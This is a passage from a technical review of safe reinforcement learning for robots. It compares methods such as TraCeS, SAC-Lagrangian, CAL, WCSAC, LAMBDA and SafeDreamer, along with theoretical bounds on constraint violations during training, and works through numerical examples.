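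The first phase has to include many kinds of failure, so SQRL gives the learner a bonus for varied behaviour. The varied data bring back the problem of pessimism, because they contain a lot of reckless behaviour that the second phase won't repeat. SQRL therefore trains the critic on separate episodes in which the critic itself blocks the riskiest actions. In these episodes, the robot continues carefully after a careful step, so the critic learns that the step is safe.

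Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a five-fingered hand. On the new tasks, it had substantially fewer incidents, such as falls and dropped objects, than standard learners and earlier safe methods, and it learned faster. In principle the second phase needs no unsafe events, because the critic has already learned from those in the first. This only works if the same actions are unsafe in both phases. The second phase updates the policy but not the critic, so if a simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the critic will keep rating steps as safe that make the real robot slip.

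Recorded failures can replace the first phase. Before training on the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave each method 1,000 recorded steps, equal to two full episodes, with each step labelled by whether the car was inside a trap. All the methods then failed less often, and the conservative critic improved the most. The labels depend only on the car's location, so an engineer could collect them by pushing a car into a trap by hand. Falls are harder to stage because the robot's speed and posture determine whether it can recover.

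*Recovery RL* (2020) also uses existing data to learn which regions are dangerous before the robot starts on its task. It adds a second policy that takes over when a violation is likely. The method traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. These results reflect both the data and the second policy, so they don't show how much the recorded violations contributed. Someone had to cause those violations to collect the data, though they could choose when and under what supervision.

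A critic trained on data collected in advance learns only from the kinds of failure in those data. If a robot's critic was trained on falls at walking speed, the robot will have to fall while running to learn about those falls, unless the critic extrapolates well.

### Working back from a verdict on the whole episode

Some harms are easy to recognize afterwards but hard to locate in time. A person watching a delivery robot might say that it behaved unacceptably without being able to name the step at which it went wrong. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, turn such verdicts into a cost for each step. A network reads an episode and outputs a factor between 0 and 1 at every step. The product of the factors up to a given step is the predicted probability that the robot has not yet broken the rule:

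$$\hat p=\prod_t \hat P_t,\qquad \tilde c_t=-\log \hat P_t.$$

Training adjusts the factors until the products match the verdicts. Suppose three steps in a bad episode have factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and all the others have 1. The predicted probability of an acceptable episode is 0.09, and the three steps' costs, the negative logs of their factors, are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61. These costs add up over an episode, so PPO-Lagrangian can use them in place of a measured cost, with a limit of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 if the designer wants 90% of episodes to be acceptable.

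If the predictions are accurate, this limit is stricter than it looks. For example, if good episodes have a predicted probability of 1 and bad ones 0.01, each bad episode adds 4.6 to the total, so the limit allows only 2.3% of episodes to be bad.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which an episode became unacceptable after more than 25 unsafe steps. The learner was not given the cost or the limit. Its final policies had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which had the true cost at every step, exceeded 25 on five tasks but earned more reward than TraCeS on 11. Some of TraCeS's safety therefore probably comes from its stricter limit rather than from more accurate detection of danger.

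In the eight longer tasks, a label arrived every 20 steps, or 50 per 1,000-step episode, and in the four shorter tasks every 5 steps. Low and colleagues also trained the network on an existing dataset before the robot began to learn. The main runs used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled episodes per task. With only 1,000, the final policies still met the limit on every task, but the two-legged walker earned 25% less reward than in the main runs. Starting without the earlier dataset also worked on the four tasks they tried, but with less reward.

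The choice of which episodes to label mattered in some tasks. TraCeS picks the episodes whose cost estimates are most uncertain relative to the size of the estimate. When Low and colleagues picked 1,000 episodes at random instead, the final cost rose from 18 to 31 on the hopper and from 24 to 31 on a task with a rolling ball.

In a separate experiment closer to the problem of falls, a person watched a simulated cheetah and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled episodes in each of three runs, TraCeS kept the cheetah upright more often than two other methods that learn from such labels. The experiment left out the task reward, so the policy had no incentive to take risks.

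TraCeS saves labelling effort but still needs unsafe events, because its network can't separate good episodes from bad ones without examples of both. In the benchmark tasks, 500 bad episodes among 1,000 labelled ones would contain at least 13,000 unsafe steps. Low and colleagues report that the policies became compliant gradually during training, but don't count the violations along the way.

The labels add little for a robot that can already detect its own falls. The credit might still help if it were assigned to the misstep that caused the fall. In the benchmark tasks, however, it tended to peak near the step where the episode crossed the limit. If the same happened with falls, the cost would appear close to the impact, and the cost critic would still have to propagate that cost back to the misstep.

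## What do the proofs guarantee about violations during learning?

Lagging critics, noisy cost measurements and slow multipliers make it hard to predict how often a particular robot will exceed its limit. Theorists have studied this question with proofs, mostly for small, idealized problems. Many of their guarantees concern the best achievable reward or the average policy, so a training run can satisfy them even if the robot exceeds its limit in half of all epochs.

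### Zero duality gap

A Lagrangian method scores a policy by its reward minus λ times its cost above the limit, and looks for the λ that makes the best achievable score as low as possible. The resulting score is never lower than the best reward achievable within the limit. In many optimization problems it is higher, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning, although nonconvex problems like this one usually have a gap.

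Suppose a wheeled robot has a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode and two policies for crossing a room. The cautious policy earns a reward of 10 with 5 unsafe steps, and the reckless one earns 30 with 45. Subtracting λ × (unsafe steps − 25) from each reward gives scores of 10 + 20λ and 30 − 20λ. The higher of the two is lowest at λ = 0.5, where both equal 20. The robot earns the most within the limit by using each policy half the time, which also gives a reward of 20, with an average of exactly 25 unsafe steps.

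The proof depends on this kind of mixing. For any two policies, there is a third whose share of time on each state-action pair is the average of theirs, so its reward and cost are also the averages of theirs. If the robot could not mix, its best safe reward would be 10 and the gap would also be 10.

At λ = 0.5, however, the reckless policy scores as well as the mixture. An algorithm can therefore have the optimal multiplier and an optimal policy for it while the robot still incurs a cost of 45. Something similar may have happened when Spoor and colleagues trained neural policies with a fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 25. The average final cost was 4.8 on the circle task and 28.1 on the pushing task, though imperfect training and the coarse choice of multipliers could also explain the differences.

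Paternain and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can find the right multiplier. It trains a policy almost to completion for the current λ, adjusts λ, and repeats. The number of adjustments is at most

$$\frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda^*)^2}{2\eta\varepsilon},$$

where ε is the desired accuracy. Going from 0 to a λ* of 2 with η = 0.02 and ε = 0.1 could take 1,000 adjustments, each after a full training run. The accuracy refers to the score at the final λ and not to the cost of any policy that the robot ran. In their demonstration, an agent on a grid learned to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Their plots show the duality gap shrinking, but not how often the agent crossed the unsafe bridge before it learned.

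The theorem requires Slater's condition, which means that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. Costs are never negative, so the condition fails when the limit is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover harms that a designer wants to rule out completely.

It also assumes a single true set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability can lie anywhere between two values and the policy has to cope with the worst case. The duality gap is then positive unless the two values are equal. Training one walking policy to stay within its limit on both dry and wet floors is a problem of this kind.

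### Signed and excess sums

To say anything about the policies used along the way, a proof has to add up their violations. There are two ways to do so over *K* epochs:

$$\text{signed sum}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad \text{excess sum}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

Safe epochs offset unsafe ones in the signed sum but not in the excess sum. If the wheeled robot alternates between its reckless and cautious policies for four epochs, the two sums are very different.

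| Epoch | Cost per episode | Signed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | +20 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | −20 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 40 |

With 20 episodes per epoch, an excess sum of 40 means 800 unsafe steps beyond the budget. The theoretical literature calls the signed sum weak and the excess sum strong. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can score zero on the weak measure while being unsafe in every second episode.

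Like an average cost budget, the signed sum suits harm that accumulates, such as gear wear, but not collisions. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) note that a self-driving car can't make up for earlier crashes by driving too carefully afterwards.

Lagrangian methods lend themselves to proofs about the signed sum because the multiplier is itself a running total of signed violations, scaled by η, and the floor at zero can only push it higher. It follows that

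$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta}$$

if the cost measurements are exact. Suppose λ starts at 0, never passes 4, and η is 0.02. The signed sum is then at most 200, however long training lasts. Over 1,000 epochs that is an average of 0.2 unsafe steps per episode above the limit. No such bound holds for the excess sum, because λ falls again in safe epochs and so loses the record of earlier violations. In the undamped toy model of the multiplier, the excess sum grows by about 112 in every cycle of 31 epochs.

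Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, proved bounds for four algorithms that learn an unknown problem with finitely many states and actions. For the two Lagrangian algorithms, they could bound only the signed sum of violations. They believe this limitation is not just a result of their proof technique, since the optimization theory behind these methods has the same limitation.

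Their other two algorithms have a bound on the excess sum. In every episode, the algorithm works out which models fit the data so far and solves a linear program for the best policy that meets the limit. This avoids an oscillating multiplier, but the linear program is very large. The smaller of the two programs has about one unknown for each combination of state, action and time step. With six joint angles rounded to ten values each, ten actions and 1,000 steps, that is 10 billion unknowns, and the program must be solved again for every episode. Both algorithms also assume the lowest costs that the data allow, so the robot tries a risky route until it has collected enough evidence against it.

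### Bounds on the excess sum

Efroni and colleagues left open whether a Lagrangian method could have a bound on the excess sum. Müller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a modified one can. They add a bonus for randomness in the policy and a term in λ² to the objective, both weighted by a small number τ. The multiplier update becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\text{clip}\big((1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big),$$

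where the clipping keeps λ between zero and a maximum. The multiplier now loses a small share of its value at each update, which damps the oscillation. The price is that the method converges to a slightly wrong answer, so τ has to be smaller for longer runs. With suitable settings, the excess sum over *K* episodes grows no faster than $K^{0.93}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

Stradi and colleagues improved this to $\sqrt K$ with a multiplier that has only two possible values. It is zero if, given the data, the current policy could be within the limit, and $(L+1)/\rho$ otherwise, where *L* is the episode length and ρ is how far the safest policy stays below the limit. The larger value is high enough that no policy gains by breaking the limit. It is about 50 for episodes of 1,000 steps and a safest policy 20 below the limit. Jumps between the two values would destabilize an ordinary learner,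 so the method uses a policy update designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. The designer has to know ρ in advance.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) combines the damping terms with a safety margin that shrinks during training, and claims that the excess sum hardly grows with the number of episodes. The table gives the average excess per episode for each growth rate.

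| Growth of the excess sum | Result | Episodes needed to halve the average excess |
|---|---|---|
| *K* | no useful guarantee | never halves |
| $K^{0.93}$ | Müller and colleagues | about 20,000 times as many |
| $\sqrt K$ | Stradi and colleagues; linear programs of Efroni and colleagues | 4 times as many |
| nearly constant | *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* | about twice as many |

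A bound on the excess sum also limits the number of serious violations. If the sum is at most 40, no more than four epochs can exceed the limit by 10 or more. Müller and colleagues conclude that their method is approximately safe in most episodes, and that the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size shrinks to zero.

These growth rates don't help predict how many times a robot will fall. The main term in the bound for the linear programs is $\sqrt{SNH^4K}$, where *S* is the number of states, *N* the largest number of states that can follow any one state, *H* the episode length, and *K* the number of episodes. For a very small problem with 1,000 states, 10 possible successors and 1,000 steps per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound drops below the worst possible outcome, in which every step is unsafe, only after 10 billion episodes. At 20 seconds per episode,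 that would take more than 6,000 years.

Müller and colleagues' simulation is more informative about actual behaviour. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary Lagrangian method kept breaking the limit throughout the run, while the damped version settled down. The ordinary method still looked better by the signed sum. They picked the settings by trial because the settings from their theorem would have needed many more episodes to show any benefit.

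Müller and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but not smaller, whereas Stooke and colleagues could shrink them by raising the multiplier's learning rate. The findings are compatible because the size of the oscillation in the toy model depends on the ratio between the policy's and the multiplier's learning rates. Müller and colleagues' equations use one rate for both, so raising it doesn't change the ratio.

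### The average policy and the last one

A bound on the signed sum also limits the expected violation of the average policy. To use that policy, an engineer stores every policy from training and picks one at random before each episode. (Averaging the weights of the neural networks would produce a different policy, with no guarantee.) In the four-epoch example, the random pick has an expected cost of 25, which meets the limit. But the robot would still run at a cost of 45 in half of its episodes, and it has already taken the 800 excess steps during training. A claim of zero violation can also refer to such an average. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), for example, proves its result for an averaged solution.

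A method has last-iterate convergence if its current policy approaches the best policy within the cost limit, so that both its lost reward and its excess cost go to zero. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) claims the first proof of last-iterate convergence that both gives a rate and lets the policy and the multiplier learn at the same speed. Classical proofs require the multiplier to learn more slowly. One of the paper's two algorithms uses damping terms like those above. The other uses optimistic gradients and converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per update.

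According to Müller and colleagues, that analysis covers a single constraint and a fully known problem. When the problem is known, training is a calculation and the robot doesn't have to move. They extended the result to several constraints, but the number of updates in their theorem grows with the tenth power of the required accuracy, so halving the error could take 1,024 times as many. They also proved last-iterate convergence for an unknown problem.

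A last-iterate result alone covers only the end of training and does not limit earlier violations. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) likewise treats last-iterate convergence as a property of the policy that training returns for deployment, not of the path taken during learning. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers both methods that fully solve for a policy at each multiplier value and methods that update the policy and the multiplier together.

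### Neural policies

The bounds on the excess sum for unknown problems rely on counting visits to each state and action. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so these bounds don't apply to PPO-Lagrangian with a neural network.

The duality result carries over better. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate any policy to within ε in every state, the gap is at most

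$$\big(B_0+\lambda B\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and *B* are the largest reward and cost per step and λ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With both maximums at 1, λ = 2, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 3, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. They acknowledge that the usual networks are not this flexible, since they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell-shaped distribution. A robot facing a post may need to go left half the time and right half the time, but a bell curve centred between the two steers it into the post.

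Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that when PPO is trained with a multiplier and a squared penalty, the policy and multiplier eventually come close to a set of possible end points. The remaining distance depends on PPO's approximation errors. They assume that every such end point meets the cost limit, so the theorem partly assumes that the final policy is safe. It does not bound how long convergence takes or how large the violations are before then. CPO's worst-case bound applies to individual updates of a neural policy, but it is usually too loose to be useful.

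### Staying within the limit from the first episode

Some methods keep every policy within the limit with high probability if the robot starts with a safe policy. The robot can then try unfamiliar behaviour a little at a time, assuming the worst case until data rule it out.

Suppose the wheeled robot has a policy with a known cost of 5, and the limit is 25. It also has an untested policy that might be unsafe on all 1,000 steps. If it uses the untested policy with probability *p*, chosen at random before each episode, its expected cost is at most 5(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*, which stays within 25 if *p* is at most 2%. The robot would need about 1,500 episodes to try the new policy 30 times. If those trials showed that the cost is at most 200, it could raise *p* to about 10%.

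In this example the robot never violates its limit, but any trial may still contain 1,000 unsafe steps. The scheme also requires the known policy's cost to be below the limit. If that cost is already 25, or if the limit is zero, *p* has to be zero and the robot learns nothing about the new policy.

Efroni and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Zheng and Ratliff that guarantees compliance at any time with high probability. It requires a safe initial policy and known transition probabilities, so it learns only the rewards and costs. The problem must also be ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can recover from any mistake, so the method doesn't suit a robot that can break a leg. Efroni and colleagues consider the method impractical because of these requirements. They say that related methods, which save up a budget by running a baseline policy and then spend it on exploration, perform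 poorly because they are too conservative.

The algorithm in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) first runs a given policy that is strictly within the limit, which causes no violations but may lose a lot of reward. The algorithm then explores optimistically, and for this phase the proof bounds only the sum of the excesses over the limit.

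### Why a learner needs prior knowledge

A robot faces two unmarked levers, one of which drops a weight on it. Before its first pull it has no data, so any algorithm must choose the left lever with the same probability *q* whichever lever is dangerous. The chance of harm is *q* if the left lever is dangerous and 1 − *q* if the right one is, so for any algorithm it is at least 50% in one of the two cases. The robot can avoid this risk by pulling neither lever, but only if it knows that doing nothing is safe, and then it never learns which lever is useful.

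Müller and colleagues make the same point about CMDPs in general. If the costs and transitions are unknown, a learner must try an action at least once to find out that it is unsafe. They regard this as a limitation of the problem, not of their algorithm, and so claim safety only in most episodes.

With a limit of zero accidents, the robot can never pull an unknown lever. Allowing some accidents helps only if the robot also has a safe option. If the limit is 0.1 accidents per episode and doing nothing is known to be safe, the robot can pull an unknown lever in one episode out of ten and stay within the limit, even if the lever always drops the weight.

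Prior knowledge can also be a simulator, a model with a known error, or an assumption that danger increases gradually. Under that assumption, a robot could nudge a lever and watch for movement overhead before pulling it. For a legged robot, the most useful prior knowledge is often a controller that already keeps it upright, because the robot can then try slightly longer strides and return to standing when one goes badly. A robot that still has to learn to stand has no safe policy to start from, so the guarantees that rely on one don't apply.

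## Do reusing data and learning a model reduce violations?

A robot without prior knowledge has to learn about danger from unsafe events, but some methods learn far more from each event than others. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO discard each batch of experience after the update, including any falls. Ray and colleagues call such methods "fundamentally limited" in how far they can reduce harm during training, and therefore find methods with a replay buffer or a learned model particularly interesting.

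The total cost of a training run is the number of steps *N* times the cost rate ρ. In simulation, replaying old data and learning a model can each cut *N* by a factor of 10 or more. The evidence on whether they also lower ρ is mixed, and on at least one task ρ was probably higher in the shorter runs.

### SAC-Lagrangian, step by step

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used off-policy algorithm that gives the policy a bonus for randomness, so the robot keeps trying different actions. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier. After each step, it stores the state *s*, the action *a*, the reward *r*, the cost *c* and the next state *s*′ in a replay buffer. It then draws a random batch of stored steps and makes four updates.

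1. **Cost critic.** The algorithm moves the estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ towards $c+\gamma\,\bar Q_c(s',a')$, where $\bar Q_c$ is the slowly updated target network and *a*′ is an action from the current policy. Because *a*′ is current, a step that an old policy took can still help to evaluate the new one.
2. **Reward critics.** Two critics learn the reward in the same way. The algorithm uses the lower of their estimates, since an overestimated reward would attract the policy.
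3. **Policy.** The algorithm changes the policy to reduce
$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q_r(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\big],$$
where α sets the size of the bonus for randomness.
4. **Multiplier.** λ rises if the average estimated cost is above the limit and falls if it is below:
$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)]-\tilde d)\big).$$

The critic estimates discounted cost, so the limit must also be discounted. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, spread evenly, becomes $\tilde d = 2.5$.

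Replay lets the algorithm learn much more from each fall. With 20 rounds of updates per robot step and batches of 256 stored steps, it uses each recorded step about 5,000 times on average. An off-policy learner can also start updating during the first episode. With PPO, a robot that starts with 300 unsafe steps per episode takes 6,000 of them in a first epoch of 20 episodes before the policy is updated.

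### Why SAC-Lagrangian still exceeds its limit

PPO-Lagrangian updates its multiplier using the cost the robot has incurred. The version above instead uses the critic's estimate of cost, averaged over states from the buffer, and both the estimate and the choice of states can be wrong.

Old data give too much weight to states that the current policy rarely visits. Suppose a wheeled robot spent most of its training in the open half of a room and has recently learned to work in the hazardous half. The buffer holds 90% old states with an estimated cost of 0.5 and 10% new ones with an estimated cost of 8. The average is 1.25, well under the limit of 2.5, so λ falls. But the robot now spends nearly all its time in the hazardous half, where a discounted cost of 8 corresponds to about 80 unsafe steps per episode.

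The critic's cost estimates tend to be too low because the policy update favors actions with low estimates, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. If ten actions each have a true cost of 3 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 1.5. The error spreads because the estimate for each state is part of the training target for the state before it. With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1, which corresponds to 10 unsafe steps in a 1000-step episode.

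Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a critic's errors matter more for cost than for reward. A reward critic can be inaccurate and still useful if it ranks the actions correctly. The cost estimate has to be accurate because the multiplier update compares it with a fixed limit. If the critic estimates a cost of 2.4, the true cost is 2.6 and the limit lies between them, λ falls when it should rise. To measure the error in SAC-Lagrangian, Wu and colleagues ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both of their example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy broke the limit. Errors of this kind may also explain why SAC-Lagrangian became more dangerous during training on the hopper in Eckel and colleagues' experiments.

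*Accelerated Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Que and Modiano, 2018) reuses old data to update the Lagrange multiplier but updates the policy on fresh data. On one simulated locomotion task, this method needed fewer samples and converged faster than the alternatives at the time.

### Several critics and a steeper penalty

Wu and colleagues changed SAC-Lagrangian in two ways and named the result CAL. The first change, conservative policy optimization, replaces the single cost critic with several that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The algorithm uses

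$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean}(Q_c^1,\dots,Q_c^E)+k\cdot\text{std}(Q_c^1,\dots,Q_c^E),$$

with four to six critics and *k* = 0.5 on nearly all tasks. Suppose four critics estimate a cost of 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.2. Their mean of 2.2 is under the limit of 2.5, but the conservative estimate is 2.54, so λ rises.

The second change, local policy convexification, adds a squared penalty like the one in APPO and applies it to the conservative estimate. The penalty, with a factor σ of 10 on most tasks, damps the oscillation. A steadier policy also fills the buffer with similar data, so the critics' estimates differ less and the safety margin shrinks, which lets the robot use more of its budget.

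Wu and colleagues tested the margin and the penalty separately. Without the margin (*k* = 0), CAL had significantly more violations during training and never reached a compliant policy on two of the three tasks in that test. Without the penalty (σ = 0), its performance oscillated severely. CAL with a small margin also had far fewer violations during training than a method that relied on the margin alone, even when that method used a much larger margin.

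The margin works only if the critics disagree. Early in training on a button-pressing task, even the conservative estimate was too low, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the task's sparse costs. Critics trained on data with almost no costs all predict costs near zero, so their standard deviation is small and adds little to the estimate. A walking robot that has rarely fallen would have the same problem.

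CAL also needs a lot of computation. It makes 20 rounds of updates per robot step on most tasks and 40 on the cheetah. On a robot that acts 50 times a second, 20 rounds per step means 1,000 a second, unless the robot pauses for the updates. When Wu and colleagues gave other off-policy methods more updates on two tasks, those methods earned more reward but did not comply better with the limit.

### Planning for the worst episodes

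Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains its critic to predict the variance of future cost as well as the mean. It treats the cost distribution as normal and penalizes the average cost of the worst outcomes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst 10% of outcomes, a common setting, this average is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, describes how WCSAC automatically tunes both the safety weight and the randomness bonus.

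WCSAC's margin reflects how much outcomes vary, whereas CAL's reflects how much the critics disagree. A critic trained on data without falls predicts a mean and variance of zero, so WCSAC has no margin where the robot has the least experience. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) argues that WCSAC updates its multiplier from the critic's own risk estimate, so if the critic underestimates the risk early in training, the penalty stays too low and the robot breaks the limit. Wu and colleagues report that learning the variance was less stable in practice than measuring disagreement among critics.

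They also compared the two methods outside simulation, on an advertising platform that bids for slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. Each advertiser sets a target return on its spending, and a violation means missing the target. The policy could change only once a week, so each week's violation rate measures how a policy performed while the system was still learning.

| Week | Violation rate, CAL | Violation rate, WCSAC |
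|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 30.4% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 22.7% |

Over the four weeks, CAL's violation rate averaged 22.3% and WCSAC's averaged 25.3%. CAL's total advertiser payments, the reward in this task, were nearly four times WCSAC's. Both methods missed almost a third of targets at the start, so neither prevented the early violations.

The more recent *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested only final policies. It trained a version of WCSAC with a fixed multiplier on four locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was within the limit in every run on two tasks, the cheetah and the ant. With OQ-SAC, a rival method, it was within the limit in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth.

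### Rehearsing accidents in a learned model

Model-based methods also store old data, but they use it to train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The policy then practices inside the model. Starting a 15-step imagined rollout from every state in a recorded 1,000-step episode gives 15,000 steps of practice, and falls in those steps do no damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes its method, LAMBDA, as learning safety from unsafe events in generated trajectories instead of real ones.

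The model must still predict what leads to an unsafe event. One solution is to specify in advance which states are unsafe. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) trained CPO largely on data generated by a learned model and used a fixed rule to compute cost from the predicted state. Their method, CMBPO, therefore had to learn how the robot moves but not which positions were unsafe. Such a rule is easy to write for distance to a wall but harder to write for a gearbox that is about to break.

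A policy trained in a learned model will exploit the model's errors. Suppose a robot can take 20 routes, all with a true cost of 30, and the model's cost predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest prediction will average about 11, so the policy chooses a route that appears well under a cost limit of 25 but exceeds it in the real environment. More training in the same model makes this worse because the policy has more chances to find an error.

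Zanger and colleagues extended CPO's worst-case bound to cover such errors. The size of the possible excess is proportional to

$$\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2+2\,\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big),$$

where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest change in the policy and $\epsilon_m$ is the largest error in the model. With γ = 0.99 and a policy change of 7%, a model error of 5% makes the bound 2.4 times as large as it would be with a perfect model. The bound is too loose to use directly, so CMBPO limits the two sources of error separately.

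The algorithm estimates model error from the disagreement within an ensemble of models. An imagined rollout stops when the accumulated disagreement reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the rollout lasts 20 steps where the models disagree by 0.05 per step but only 4 where they disagree by 0.25. If the average disagreement is too high, the algorithm mixes in more real data. Stopping rollouts based on disagreement clearly helped in the experiments, whereas a fixed schedule of ever longer rollouts often damaged the critics temporarily or permanently. The benefit of adjusting the share of real data was less clear.

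LAMBDA, whose policy learns from camera images, uses a pessimistic estimate of cost to allow for model error. It samples several plausible models, simulates the same policy in each, and takes the highest predicted return and the highest predicted cost. If five models predict costs of 18, 20, 22, 24 and 31, the average of 23 would meet a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses 31 and makes the policy safer. Using the highest return encourages exploration. Like CAL's margin, the pessimistic cost estimate fails when the sampled models are all wrong in the same way, for example because the data contain no accidents of a certain kind. LAMBDA met the cost limit on all six tasks in a standard subset of Safety Gym.

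*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar combination, planning optimistically about the unknown dynamics and pessimistically about the constraints. The robot provably stays safe during learning and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time, provided that the constraints and dynamics meet regularity assumptions and the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The paper also reports safety during learning on standard benchmarks for a practical variant designed for high-dimensional problems such as control from images.

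### Planning before each step

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses the model in two ways. In the first, the robot plans before every action. The algorithm samples many action sequences, runs them through the model and scales up each sequence's predicted cost over the planning horizon to estimate its cost over a full episode. With a 15-step horizon and a 1,000-step episode, one predicted unsafe step scales up to about 67, so the sequence fails a limit of 25. If enough sequences meet the limit, the algorithm refines those with the highest reward. Otherwise it refines those with the lowest cost. It repeats this several times, and the robot then takes the first action of the resulting plan.

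Planning at every step is slow, so Huang and colleagues also trained a fast policy on 15-step imagined rollouts with an augmented Lagrangian penalty. In test episodes at the end of training, after 2 million steps on five camera-based navigation tasks, this version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues also write that their methods behaved safely from the beginning of training. The tasks made this easier, because each episode starts in a safe place and a robot that stands still has no cost.

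Their experiments also show that a good model isn't enough for safety. One comparison method planned with the simulator itself, which amounts to a perfect model, but had no cost critic to estimate costs beyond its short planning horizon. It struggled to stay safe on a button task with moving obstacles. Another method, Safe SLAC, could not reduce its cost below a certain level, which Huang and colleagues attribute to errors in its learned model.

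Model-based PPO-Lagrangian (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) trains PPO-Lagrangian using an ensemble of learned models. Spoor and colleagues say it converges faster. In two tests by Huang and colleagues with ordinary sensor readings, its reward stopped rising once its cost was fairly low.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy on rollouts from a world model, which was itself trained on recorded driving data. Training the policy therefore causes no new unsafe events, but the model can learn only about the dangers in the recordings.

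### Shorter training or fewer unsafe steps per hour?

The next table shows how much a shorter run alone can reduce the number of unsafe steps. The third column is based on an assumed average of exactly 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 in each run. The last column gives the share of steps that would have to be unsafe for each run to match the first row's 250,000 unsafe steps.

| Training run | Steps | Unsafe steps at the limit | Share needed to reach 250,000 |
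|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian or CPO, simpler robots (Ray and colleagues) | 10,000,000 | 250,000 | 2.5% |
| Five on-policy methods (Wu and colleagues) | 5,000,000 | 125,000 | 5% |
| SafeDreamer and LAMBDA (Huang and colleagues) | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 12.5% |
| CAL and WCSAC, harder button task (Wu and colleagues) | 200,000 | 5,000 | impossible |

An off-policy method that trains for 200,000 steps could be unsafe at every step and still have fewer unsafe steps than a compliant PPO-Lagrangian run with 250,000. But this comparison favors the short runs, because Wu and colleagues used modified Safety Gym tasks that speed up learning and ran the on-policy methods for 5 million steps to show their final performance, which those methods may have approached earlier.

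Cost rates have the opposite bias. They favor long runs, because the dangerous early period is averaged over more steps. The fairest comparison counts the violations that occur before each method reaches the same return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) allows this comparison by plotting return against total violations instead of steps.

Zanger and colleagues summed each method's cost, in thousands, until it had a policy that met the limit and reached a given return. The three simulated tasks were an ant running past walls that it could knock over, a cheetah running behind a moving obstacle, and the ant circling inside a corridor.

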